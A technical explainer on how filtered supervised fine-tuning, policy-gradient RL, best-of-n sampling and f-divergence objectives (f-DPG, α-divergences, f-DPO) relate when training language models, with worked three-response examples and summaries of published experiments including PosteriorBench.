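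After the first step, the samples are stale because they come from the reference model rather than the current policy, and this can have a large effect. If training follows the exact policy gradient in very small steps, with fresh samples throughout, the odds of the second response over the third rise from 3 to 1 to about 8 to 1 when the pass rate reaches 90%, and to 24 to 1 at 99%. The more common response appears in more samples, so training reinforces it more, and the average reward has no term that would restore the original ratio. Filtered SFT on the original samples also raises the odds at first, to a little over 4 to 1, but they then return to 3 to 1 because the training data contain the two responses in that ratio.

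Filtered SFT therefore differs from the policy gradient mainly in how often the trainer resamples. Resampling after every step gives the policy gradient, while training to convergence between rounds gives a series of forward-KL projections. For this reason, Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to the policy gradient. They note that it differs by taking several gradient steps on each batch and by decoding greedily, which means always choosing the most probable next token. Greedy decoding also changes the target, since it produces one response per prompt instead of a sample from the filtered model.

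### A lower bound on the reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, relate the two methods through their objectives. They start from the policy's pass rate, written as an average over the reference model:

Σ π(y) v(y) = Σ π_ref(y) v(y) · ( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

This step assumes that the policy gives no probability to responses that the reference model could never produce. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Applying this to the ratio π/π_ref gives

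pass rate ≥ Σ π_ref(y) v(y) · [ 1 + log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The only part of the right-hand side that depends on π is the log-likelihood of the passing responses, which filtered SFT maximizes. In terms of the forward KL, the bound is

pass rate ≥ A · [ 1 − log A − KL(π_f ‖ π) ]

| Policy | Probabilities | Pass rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
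| Tilted policy (β = 0.5) | (0.17, 0.62, 0.21) | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Filtered model | (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 1 | 0.77 |
| Second response only | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −∞ |

The bound is exact at the reference model and loosens as the policy moves away. The last two policies both pass every time, but the bound is minus infinity for the one that never produces the third response. This slack is why filtered SFT keeps both passing responses, since maximizing the pass rate alone would not require keeping both. Qin and Springenberg treat the slack as a defect to remove, which is reasonable for a developer who wants only reward.

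### Importance-weighted SFT

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg introduce a distribution q, which the trainer may choose, and weight each surviving response by q(y)/π_ref(y). If q is the current policy, the weighted gradient is

Σ π_ref(y) · ( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) · v(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ π(y) v(y) ∇log π(y)

which is the policy gradient again. The weights correct for the staleness of the samples.

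For example, a player chooses between a left lever that pays out half the time and a right lever that always pays out. The data come from a player who picks at random, so after filtering, the right lever appears twice as often as the left. Filtered SFT learns to pull the right lever two thirds of the time and wins 5/6 of its games. With importance weights, training converges on always pulling the right lever. Repeated rounds of plain filtering would also approach that policy, because in this example each further round doubles the odds in favor of the right lever, to 4 to 1 and then 8 to 1.

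The weighted method no longer minimizes a forward KL to the filtered model, and Qin and Springenberg note that it collapses onto one action. This collapse is correct with these levers but would be undesirable if several answers were equally good. The weights can also become extreme. If the policy gives every token of a 1,000-token response 1% more probability than the reference does, the weight for the whole response is about 21,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore take q from a slightly older copy of the policy and clip or smooth the weights.

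Qin and Springenberg tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 curated reasoning examples. It scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for plain SFT on the same data. It gained 3.5 points on a set of difficult science questions and 0.4 on an easier mathematics test. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the largest gain amounts to three problems. The experiment also departs from the theory by using their own starting model as π_ref, because another company's model had written the examples and its probabilities were unavailable. As a result, the weights no longer correct for where the samples came from. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) included importance-weighted SFT as a baseline and found that it trained much like the paper's own method but performed worse.

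*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes a different weight. It attributes SFT's weaker generalization to the factor 1/π(y), which also appears for SFT in the formula of Lv and colleagues. Multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability cancels this factor. Training then maximizes the average probability of the demonstrated tokens instead of their average log-probability, which removes the heavy penalty for giving those tokens very low probability. Applied to whole responses in the three-response example, this objective would put all the probability on the second response, because it is the most common one in the filtered data. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reweighting improves results on some reasoning tasks but is unstable on others.

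### Best-of-n

Developers can also use the reward without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Fine-tuning on the selected responses, as RAFT does, fits the model to the best-of-n distribution by minimizing forward KL.

Suppose first that no two samples ever tie. Let u be a response's rank under the reference model, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Ranks are uniform under the reference model, and the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL from the reference model is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. Since log u averages −1/n among them, the result is

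log n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers used this formula as the exact KL of best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true KL never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, so that the same response is rarely sampled twice. Long free-form answers often meet this condition, but short ones may not.

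The three-response example behaves like the two-output model.

| n | Pass rate | log n − (n − 1)/n | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.9997 | 1.84 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.62 | 0.92 |

With a yes-or-no reward, best-of-n selects a passing response with probability 1 − (1 − A)ⁿ, and a selected response that passes has the same distribution as a sample from the filtered model. Best-of-n is therefore exactly a tilted policy, with a β that depends on the prompt. As n grows, it approaches the filtered model, so its KL cannot exceed −log A. With graded rewards, the match is no longer exact because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, while tilting depends on the size of the rewards.

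The KL in the opposite direction, from best-of-n to the reference, is much larger. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds it by n − 1 − log n, which is 94 nats at n = 100, compared with 3.6 for the usual direction. It is larger because it averages the log-probability ratio over the reference model's samples, including those in the bottom half of the ranking, which best-of-100 almost never returns.

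### What filtering leaves out

Filtered SFT discards every failure. Plain policy gradient ignores failures too, because their reward is zero, but RL algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt, so that a failure lowers the probability of the output that failed. With fresh samples, the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged and only reduces its noise. With a fixed set of samples, discarding failures loses information. In the lever example, the filtered data don't show that the left lever lost half its games.

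The baseline also shifts training away from easy prompts. With 16 samples per prompt, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time adds about 14 examples to the filtered data on average, while one that it solves 5% of the time adds fewer than one. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly criticizes SFT on demonstrations for giving problems the model has mastered the same weight as problems it cannot solve. The paper instead weights each example by one minus the model's current success rate.

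A prompt that the model never solves adds no training samples. Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR stopped improving once it solved no new training problems. They added a step in which the model sees the correct answer as a hint, writes reasoning that leads to it, and then trains on that reasoning as if it had not seen the answer. Sampling with the hint approximates sampling from the filtered model when ordinary sampling finds no correct solutions. With this step, STaR reached 89.5% on adding numbers of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without written reasoning. However, in preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that the hint substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning.

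RL with fresh samples has a similar difficulty with unsolved prompts. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an artificial form of arithmetic, then ran RL on problems that chained three to five parts together. RL helped substantially when the earlier SFT data included two-part chains, but otherwise brought no improvement, even though the model could already solve the separate parts. They note that an earlier study found RL did teach a model to combine skills it already had, so the limit may depend on the task.

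## How do f-divergences put both methods in one family?

Forward KL and reverse KL both compare a model with its target through the ratio of the two probabilities for each response. They differ only in the function they apply to that ratio. Other functions give other members of the same family, called f-divergences, and one gradient formula covers them all. With this formula, an experimenter can keep the target fixed and change only the divergence, which isn't possible when comparing SFT with RL.

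### The definition

Let p be the target and π the model, and choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, called the generator. The f-divergence is

D_f(π ‖ p) = Σ p(y) f( π(y) / p(y) )

The ratio π/p averages 1 over samples from the target. The average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so the divergence is at least f(1) = 0. If f is strictly convex at 1, the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. When the model can produce responses that the target rules out, the definition adds the model's total probability on those responses times f'(∞), the limit of f's slope as the ratio grows.

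The definition dates from the 1960s. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of that field, cites papers from 1963, 1966 and 1967 for it.

| Divergence | Generator f(t), with t = π/p | Slope f'(t) | f'(∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | −1/t | 0 |
| Reverse KL | t log t | 1 + log t | ∞ |
| Total variation | ½ \|t − 1\| | −½ below 1, ½ above 1 | ½ |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | log(2t/(t+1)) | log 2 |
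| α-divergence (0 < α < 1) | (t^α − αt − (1 − α)) / (α(α − 1)) | (t^(α−1) − 1) / (α − 1) | 1/(1 − α) |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Jensen–Shannon, as written here, is the KL from the model to the average of the two distributions plus the KL from the target to that average. (Many authors halve it.)

Published tables of generators often differ in two harmless ways. Some authors make the target the first argument of the divergence, which replaces f(t) with t·f(1/t), so that −log t gives reverse KL. Others add a multiple of t − 1 to the generator, which leaves the divergence unchanged because t − 1 averages to zero.

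In the earlier example with two good answers, forward KL became infinite when the model stopped giving the second answer, which it had given 1% of the time. The same change raises total variation only from 0.49 to 0.50, and Jensen–Shannon from 0.39 to 0.43. Total variation can never exceed 1, and Jensen–Shannon can never exceed 1.39, so no single missing or forbidden response can dominate either one.

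### The gradient is a policy gradient

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, proved that a trainer can minimize any f-divergence using only samples from the model. Differentiating the definition gives

∇D_f(π ‖ p) = Σ p(y) f'( π(y)/p(y) ) · ∇π(y)/p(y)

The two factors of p(y) cancel. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇D_f(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) f'( π(y)/p(y) ) ∇log π(y)

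Gradient descent moves against this gradient. It is therefore the same as a policy-gradient step with the reward

R(y) = −f'( π(y)/p(y) )

Go and colleagues call R the pseudo-reward and the method f-DPG. Unlike an ordinary reward, R changes as the model changes, but the trainer can treat it as a constant within each step. The theorem requires that the model can always produce everything the target can, or that the set of responses it can produce never changes. A language model with a softmax output layer meets both conditions. (The pseudocode in the paper leaves out the minus sign, so a literal implementation would increase the divergence.)

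KL-regularized RL follows from choosing reverse KL as the divergence and the tilted policy as the target. With f'(t) = 1 + log t and p = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, the pseudo-reward is

R(y) = r(y)/β − log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − log Z − 1

The last two terms are the same for every response, so they act as a baseline and can be dropped. Multiplying the rest by β gives r − β log(π/π_ref), the usual KL-penalized reward.

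Choosing forward KL gives the distributional policy gradient (DPG), the algorithm behind Generative Distributional Control. Here f'(t) = −1/t, so the pseudo-reward is p(y)/π(y) and the descent direction is

Σ π(y) · ( p(y)/π(y) ) ∇log π(y) = Σ p(y) ∇log π(y)

The right-hand side is the SFT gradient on samples from the target, but the algorithm samples from the model and scores those samples, as RL does. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) show in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the same formula becomes filtered SFT (rejection-sampling fine-tuning) if the target is the filtered model and the samples come from the reference model instead of the current one. They also note that DPG wastes fewer samples as the model improves and keeps drawing new ones, whereas filtered SFT can overfit a fixed set.

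The trainer has to know p(y), at least up to the constant Z. An error in Z only shifts every pseudo-reward by the same amount under reverse KL, but under total variation and Jensen–Shannon it changes which responses count as too rare. Go and colleagues estimated Z with a running average, over all samples so far, of the unnormalized target probability divided by π(y). In a task where they could calculate the true Z, the estimate converged to it, and the resulting models did not differ significantly from models trained with the true value.

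### What the pseudo-rewards encourage

The table gives the pseudo-reward for a response when its probability under the target is 100 times its probability under the model, equal to it, one-hundredth of it, or zero.

| Divergence | p/π = 100 | p/π = 1 | p/π = 1/100 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 3.6 | −1 | −5.6 | −∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.9 | 0 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
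| Total variation | 0.5 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Only the differences within a row matter, because a baseline can absorb any constant.

Under forward KL, a response that the model neglects gets a pseudo-reward 99 higher than one with the right probability, while a nearly forbidden response gets one only 0.99 lower. Forward KL therefore pushes the model strongly toward missing responses, but its push away from bad ones is weak and bounded. Forward KL also makes the gradient noisy, because a few samples with large ratios can outweigh everything else in a batch. A response with a ratio of 1,000 gets 100 times the pseudo-reward of one with a ratio of 10, compared with less than four times as much under Jensen–Shannon and the same amount under total variation. Large ratios are common in text because, as with importance weights, small differences at each token multiply over a whole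 response.

Reverse KL gives moderate rewards to responses that the model produces too rarely and unlimited penalties to those the target rules out. A model trained on it quickly learns to avoid regions where the target has little probability, and Go and colleagues suggest that this is why it concentrates on part of the target. The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward grows slowly in one direction and levels off in the other. The total variation pseudo-reward does not depend on the size of the ratio, which protects it from outliers but causes trouble near the optimum, where tiny differences flip it between −0.5 and 0.5.

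These differences take time to appear when the reward is a yes-or-no check. At the reference model, all passing responses share one ratio to the target, and all failing responses share another. Each finite pseudo-reward therefore takes just two values, and every divergence pushes the model in the same direction until training makes the ratios uneven within either group. If each response in the three-response example with β = 0.5 instead has its own score, the first descent direction is (−0.43, 0.32, 0.11) for forward KL and (−0.48, 0.36, 0.12) for reverse KL.

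### When nobody knows the target's probabilities

f-DPG cannot imitate a demonstrator whose probabilities are unknown. Research on robot control had already found a way to minimize f-divergences in that case. For any function T, and with the generator now applied to p/π,

D_f ≥ Σ p(y) T(y) − Σ π(y) f\*(T(y))

where f\*(s) is the largest value of us − f(u) over all u. Both sums are averages over samples, so a trainer can estimate the divergence by adjusting a network T to make the right-hand side as large as possible. In adversarial imitation, T is the discriminator, and RL lowers the estimate.

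Ghasemipour and colleagues built a general method of this kind. Independently, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues also placed DAgger in the family in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019). DAgger repeatedly asks the expert what it would do in situations the learner has reached. Ke and colleagues show that DAgger's loss is an upper bound on the total variation between learner and expert.

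Ke and colleagues argued for reverse KL. In their example, an expert avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. A learner whose steering follows a bell curve of fixed width can't match both choices. It often hits the tree if trained with forward KL, but commits to one side if trained with reverse KL. In their experiments, learners trained with reverse KL settled on one of the expert's habits, while those trained with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence steered between them. The argument assumes that the learner can't represent the expert's full behavior and that one good habit is enough for the task.

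In simulations by Ghasemipour and colleagues, the experts had no such competing habits, and the direction of the KL divergence made little difference. With four demonstrations of a four-legged robot walking, the forward-KL version scored 6,607 and the reverse-KL version 6,024. Ghasemipour and colleagues said that either adversarial version could beat the other with enough tuning, and that their results neither supported nor refuted an advantage for mode-seeking.

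Ghasemipour and colleagues' forward-KL method may not have followed the forward-KL gradient, however. Its reward is −(p/π) log(p/π), whose average over the policy's samples is −KL(p ‖ π). But an RL algorithm treats the reward as fixed during an update, and by Go and colleagues' theorem the correct fixed reward is p/π. Near the optimum, the method's reward instead falls as p/π rises. An action that the expert takes twice as often as the learner should get an above-average reward, but it gets −1.39, while an action they take equally often gets 0. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed this odd shape and interpreted it as approaching the expert's behavior from the outside in. The method worked in their simulations, but perhaps not by minimizing forward KL.

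Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (*Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, 2020) later tried this approach with various f-divergences on the harder problem of imitating an expert whose actions are hidden. Training was numerically unstable, and they had to rewrite the objective to train even reasonably well.

### From forward to reverse KL with α-divergences

The α-divergences form a continuous path between the two KL directions. As α goes to 0 the divergence becomes forward KL, and as α goes to 1 it becomes reverse KL. At α = ½ it is a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance, which treats model and target alike. The pseudo-reward is

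R(y) = [ (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1 ] / (1 − α)

| α | p/π = 100 | p/π = 1/100 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 18 | −1.8 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | −3.7 | −10 |
| 1 (reverse KL) | 4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |

Raising α shrinks the reward for neglected responses and increases the penalty for forbidden ones.

Kruszewski and colleagues used this family to train toward the model filtered by a yes-or-no check v(y). Reverse KL to that target is infinite for any ordinary language model, but every α below 1 gives a finite value. At α = 0.999, the pseudo-reward depends on (p/π)^0.001. For a passing response, this term is 1.005 when the ratio is 100 and 0.995 when it is 1/100. For a failing response, it is exactly 0. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, the pseudo-reward is therefore almost equal to v(y), and the update is almost that of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient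 algorithm with no KL penalty. If the target were the tilted policy instead, the limit as α approaches 1 would give KL-regularized RL.

A formula that Kruszewski and colleagues prove explains what happens to diversity on the way. Let μ be the policy's pass rate and π_pass the policy conditioned on passing. Then

D_α(π ‖ p) = (1 − μ^α) / (α(1 − α)) + μ^α D_α(π_pass ‖ p)

The first term penalizes failures, and the second measures how far the proportions among the passing responses are from those in the target. As α approaches 1, the first term grows roughly as (1 − μ)/(1 − α) while the second stays finite, so eventually a higher pass rate outweighs any distortion among the passing responses.

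The three-response example, where the filtered model is (0, 0.75, 0.25), shows the switch. The tilted policy for β = 0.5 keeps the correct 3-to-1 ratio between the passing responses but fails 17% of the time. A lopsided policy of (0.05, 0.94, 0.01) fails only 5% of the time but gives the third response just 1% of the time.

| α | Divergence of tilted policy | Divergence of lopsided policy |
|---|---|---|
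| 0 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 16.9 | 5.2 |

The tilted policy is closer to the target at α = 0.5 and below, and the lopsided one is closer at 0.9 and above. Neither matches the target exactly, whereas the filtered model has a divergence of zero at every α. Minimizing the divergence would therefore not make a model that could reach the filtered model lopsided.

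Kruszewski and colleagues found the method unstable at about α = 0.5 and below, so they capped (p/π)^(1−α) − 1 at 10. At α = 0, the cap takes effect when p/π exceeds 11. At the start of training, this ratio for a passing answer is one over the pass rate, so the cap applies to passing answers on every problem that the model solves less than about 9% of the time. Their method at α = 0 therefore only approximates forward KL, and it differs most on the hardest problems. They tested the method on theorem proving in the proof checker Lean, where changing α traded accuracy on a single attempt against the variety of proofs.

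### The f-DPG experiments

Go and colleagues compared forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon on 13 tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. These models are very small by current standards, but the experiments change the divergence while keeping the target distribution fixed, which is still uncommon.

One target was a tilted policy with β = 0.1 and the logarithm of a sentiment classifier's score as its reward. As the textbook picture suggests, training on reverse KL gave by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest sentiment score, but failed to reduce the other three divergences. It also produced texts that were more fluent and more alike, with an overlap between samples (self-BLEU) of 0.70, against 0.62 to 0.65 for the others. Training on any of the other three divergences reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

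The lexical tasks required the text to contain a given word. "Amazing" appeared in about one in 1,000 of the original model's texts and "Wikileaks" in about one in 125,000. Go and colleagues used both the filtered model and a tilted policy as targets. They left out reverse KL for the filtered model because it is infinite there. Training on forward KL gave the worst results on every measure, even forward KL itself. By the end of training, models trained on forward KL produced the required word 45% of the time, compared with 60% for reverse KL and total variation and 66% for Jensen–Shannon. Reverse KL tended to lower entropy here too, but the generated sentences showed no significant difference in diversity.

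In the distributional tasks, the target specified a property of the outputs as a whole, such as equal shares of biographies about women and men. Reverse KL did best on the biographies, though it lost some entropy, and forward KL again did worst. Another task aimed to make descriptions of Muslims as favorable as descriptions of Christians. The original model was already close to this target, and total variation trained poorly because its pseudo-reward kept changing sign.

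Go and colleagues trained a small T5 model to write summaries that name at least four people, places or organizations, all present in the source article. Training with the Jensen–Shannon divergence brought the model closer to this target than training with forward KL. The summaries also became more similar to human-written ones, although the training didn't use any.

Minimizing forward KL directly can be a poor way to lower it. Go and colleagues attribute this to noise in the gradient, and a control experiment supports them. They took a GPT-2 that had been fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it back toward the original GPT-2. The model family contains this target, so misspecification cannot explain poor convergence. The forward-KL version still made slow progress and even moved away from the target in total variation. The reverse-KL version lost a good deal of entropy early on, which could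 be mistaken for mode-seeking, but it then recovered the entropy and converged to the target.

Go and colleagues found that larger batches made forward KL less noisy, but it still performed worse than the other divergences. They had chosen the settings for forward KL and reused them for the others, so the tuning did not favor the others. The ranking of the divergences on the sentiment task stayed the same for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They recommended Jensen–Shannon as a sensible default.

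The result applies to forward KL estimated from the model's own samples. SFT also minimizes forward KL, but its samples come from the target and have equal weight, so it avoids the huge ratios. The experiments are therefore poor evidence against SFT, and they don't separate the effect of each divergence from the noise in estimating it.

### PosteriorBench

Go and colleagues estimated their divergences from the trained model's own samples. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench* that such estimates can miss parts of the target that the model rarely samples. Their benchmark avoids this problem by using exact samples from the target.

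Xun and colleagues wanted a way to study rare, unwanted behavior in language models. The target is the filtered model for a check that looks for the behavior, and a good method produces many realistic and varied examples with little compute. To obtain true examples, they drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from 2026. They then used simple text-matching rules to pick out responses with, for instance, profanity, a Chinese character or a mention of goblins. The behaviors in the 21 tasks have probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

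The score uses both forward and reverse KL to compare a trained model's responses that show the behavior with the true ones. Discarding responses that don't show the behavior keeps reverse KL finite, and a cap of 50 nats per response keeps forward KL finite. A model that shows the behavior less than 10% of the time fails and gets the score of a sampler that always returns the same response.

The simplest training method, filtered SFT on samples from the original model, was the hardest to beat. With larger amounts of compute, the earlier training methods had higher forward and reverse KL than SFT did for the same compute, except that one method's reverse KL was lower by less than one standard error at the most compute it was given. But SFT needed about a million model calls to match methods that only involve writing a suitable system prompt.

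The two f-DPG versions did much worse than GFlowNet fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce each response in proportion to a given score. With about 500,000 model calls on 12 of the tasks, the forward-KL version averaged 35.1 nats of forward KL and 66.2 of reverse KL. Jensen–Shannon, the default that Go and colleagues recommended, averaged 35.6 and 75.1, while GFlowNet fine-tuning reached 10.9 and 14.1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Jensen–Shannon, because Xun and colleagues tuned only the forward-KL version and used the same settings for both.

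SFT and the forward-KL version of f-DPG have the same target, divergence and average gradient, so neither the target nor the direction of the KL can explain the gap between them. They use their samples differently. SFT weights all examples equally and trains on them repeatedly, with a median of 304 examples per task at about a million calls. f-DPG uses each response once, weights it by a ratio that can be very large, and learns nothing until the model produces a response that shows the behavior. Another difference is that SFT updated only the last four of the model's 24 layers, while f-DPG updated all of them.

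Rarity explains much of the failure. At about 500,000 calls, every failed run was on a behavior with a probability below 1%, and most were on behaviors below 1 in 10,000. On the eight rarest tasks, the original model shows the behavior less than once in 10,000 responses.

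## What changes when the RL penalty is a different divergence?

The f-DPG experiments trained the model to minimize its divergence from a target distribution. KL-regularized RL instead weighs the reward against a penalty for diverging from the reference model. Papers on aligning models with f-divergences may use the divergence in either way. *MaD-RL* (2026), for example, makes it the objective, using RL to bring a model's answers closer to a target distribution under forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon. In a third use, *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) estimates an f-divergence between the distributions of high-reward and low-reward responses.

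A single update can contain both uses. *EMA Policy Gradient* writes the RL update as the gradient of a divergence to the target plus β times the gradient of a KL to the reference model. When rewards are yes-or-no and the target keeps only correct responses, changing the divergence to the target only changes how much weight each prompt gets. Forward KL gives a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time nine times the weight of one it solves 90% of the time. Jensen–Shannon gives it about three times the weight, and reverse KL weights all prompts equally. In the paper's experiments, which all used the same penalty to the reference model, models trained with some of these weightings learned faster than those trained with the standard one.

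### The optimum under a general penalty

Replacing the KL penalty with an f-divergence to the reference model gives the objective

J_f(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

The probabilities must sum to one, which brings in a constant λ, the Lagrange multiplier. At the optimum, every response with nonzero probability satisfies

r(y) − β f'( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

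π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f')⁻¹( (r(y) − λ)/β )

where (f')⁻¹ is the inverse of the slope of f, and λ takes the value that makes the total equal one. For some divergences the formula can give a negative number. The optimum then gives that response zero probability, and λ shifts so that the rest still sum to one.

The table applies this to the three-response example, where the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and β = 0.5. The chi-squared divergence has the generator ½(t − 1)².

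| Penalty | π/π_ref at the optimum | λ | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp((r − λ)/β − 1) | 0.13 | (0.17, 0.62, 0.21) |
| Forward KL | β/(λ − r) | 1.26 | (0.24, 0.57, 0.19) |
| Chi-squared | 1 + (r − λ)/β | 0.40 | (0.12, 0.66, 0.22) |

Under reverse KL, probability grows exponentially with reward, which gives the tilted policy. Under chi-squared, it grows linearly, and λ is the reference model's average reward. Under forward KL, λ satisfies 0.3/λ + 0.2/(λ − 1) = 1, and probability rises more steeply as the reward approaches λ.

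The constant λ has to be inside the inverse function. Dividing by a normalizing constant afterwards works for reverse KL, because subtracting inside an exponential is the same as dividing outside it, but it fails for other divergences. For chi-squared, dividing afterwards would give (0.33, 0.50, 0.17), which has an objective value of 0.59, compared with 0.64 for the true optimum.

A forward-KL penalty does not turn RL into the minimization of a forward KL to its optimum. If π* is the optimal policy, t is π/π_ref and t* is π*/π_ref, and no response has been clipped to zero, then

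J_f(π*) − J_f(π) = β Σ π_ref(y) [ f(t) − f(t*) − f'(t*)(t − t*) ]

For reverse KL, the sum on the right is KL(π ‖ π*), as in the original identity. For forward KL, it is the average over the reference model's samples of π/π* − 1 − log(π/π*), which is neither KL direction between π and π*. For chi-squared, it is half the average squared difference between t and t*. So if the model cannot represent the optimum, each penalty leads to a different approximation, and the usual mode-covering and mode-seeking descriptions do not directly predict which one.

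### What the shape of the penalty does

The two correct responses keep their 3-to-1 ratio under all three penalties. The optimal π/π_ref depends only on the reward, so responses with equal rewards always keep their relative probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues use this property to explain lost diversity. If a different penalty makes correct answers more varied, the cause must be unfinished training, a limited model or unequal rewards.

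For a single prompt with a yes-or-no reward, changing the penalty is equivalent to changing β. At β = 0.5, the forward-KL optimum is the same as the reverse-KL optimum (the tilted policy) at β = 0.64, and the chi-squared optimum is the same as the reverse-KL optimum at β = 0.42. The equivalence doesn't hold across prompts, because the matching β depends on how often the reference model passes each one.

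| Reference model's pass rate | Reverse KL, β = 0.5 | Forward KL, β = 0.5 | Chi-squared, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83% | 76% | 88% |
| 10% | 45% | 59% | 28% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 51% | 3.0% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 50% | 0.0003% |

Forward KL has the lowest pass rate on the easy prompt and by far the highest on the hard ones. It penalizes the model for giving too little probability to answers the reference model produces, but hardly at all for producing answers the reference model almost never does. Moving half the probability onto a one-in-a-million answer adds only 0.69 nats of forward KL, because every other answer keeps half its old probability. With reverse KL, the penalty for the same move is about 13β per unit of probability moved. RL can reach such an optimum only if the model samples the rare answer at least once, so the difference matters less in practice than in the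 table.

The penalties also differ in how much of each response's reference probability they preserve. Under forward KL, no response can fall below β/(β + R) of its reference probability, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. At β = 0.1 and R = 1, every response, including wrong answers, keeps at least one eleventh of its reference probability. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the forward-KL optimum still fails 5.8% of the time, compared with 0.007% for reverse KL and never for chi-squared. The chi-squared optimum in this example is exactly the filtered model at any β of 0.4 or less.

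With graded rewards, the ratio between good responses does change. If the second response earns 0.9 instead of 1, its ratio to the third falls from 3 to 2.7 under chi-squared, 2.5 under reverse KL and 2 under forward KL. Of the three, forward KL is the most sensitive to small differences between high rewards. *EMA Policy Gradient* proves more generally that a forward-KL penalty has the same optimum as a reverse-KL penalty with a transformed reward, which stretches the differences between high rewards.

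The same β can also give penalties of different strengths under different divergences. Near the reference model, a penalty's strength depends on β times the curvature of f at 1. That curvature is 1 for both KL directions and for ½(t − 1)², but it is 2 for the common alternative (t − 1)², ½ for Jensen–Shannon as defined earlier, and ¼ for the halved version. An experiment that uses the same β for every divergence therefore mixes the effects of the penalty's shape and strength.

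### f-DPO

DPO uses the formula for the tilted policy to train on preferences without a separate reward model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, do the same for other penalties and call the method f-DPO. They turn the general optimum around to express the reward through the policy:

r(y) = β f'( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + λ

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, the probability that people prefer response w to response l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ is the logistic function. The unknown λ is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels. The loss for a pair is therefore

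−log σ( β f'( π(w)/π_ref(w) ) − β f'( π(l)/π_ref(l) ) )

With f'(t) = 1 + log t, this is the ordinary DPO loss. With forward KL, the expression inside σ becomes β(π_ref(l)/π(l) − π_ref(w)/π(w)). At the forward-KL optimum of the three-response example, π/π_ref is 0.396 for the wrong response and 1.906 for a right one, so the expression equals 0.5 × (2.525 − 0.525) = 1, the true difference in reward.

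The method needs a reference model that gives every response some probability, and a divergence whose derivative f' is invertible and undefined at zero. For the divergences that qualify, f' falls to minus infinity as a response's probability approaches zero, so the optimum never gives a response zero probability. Both KL directions, Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences between the two KLs qualify. Chi-squared does not, and in the example at β = 0.2 its optimum gives the wrong response zero probability whether that response earns 0 or −5, so the reward cannot be recovered from the policy. Total variation fails because its derivative takes only two values and so cannot be inverted.

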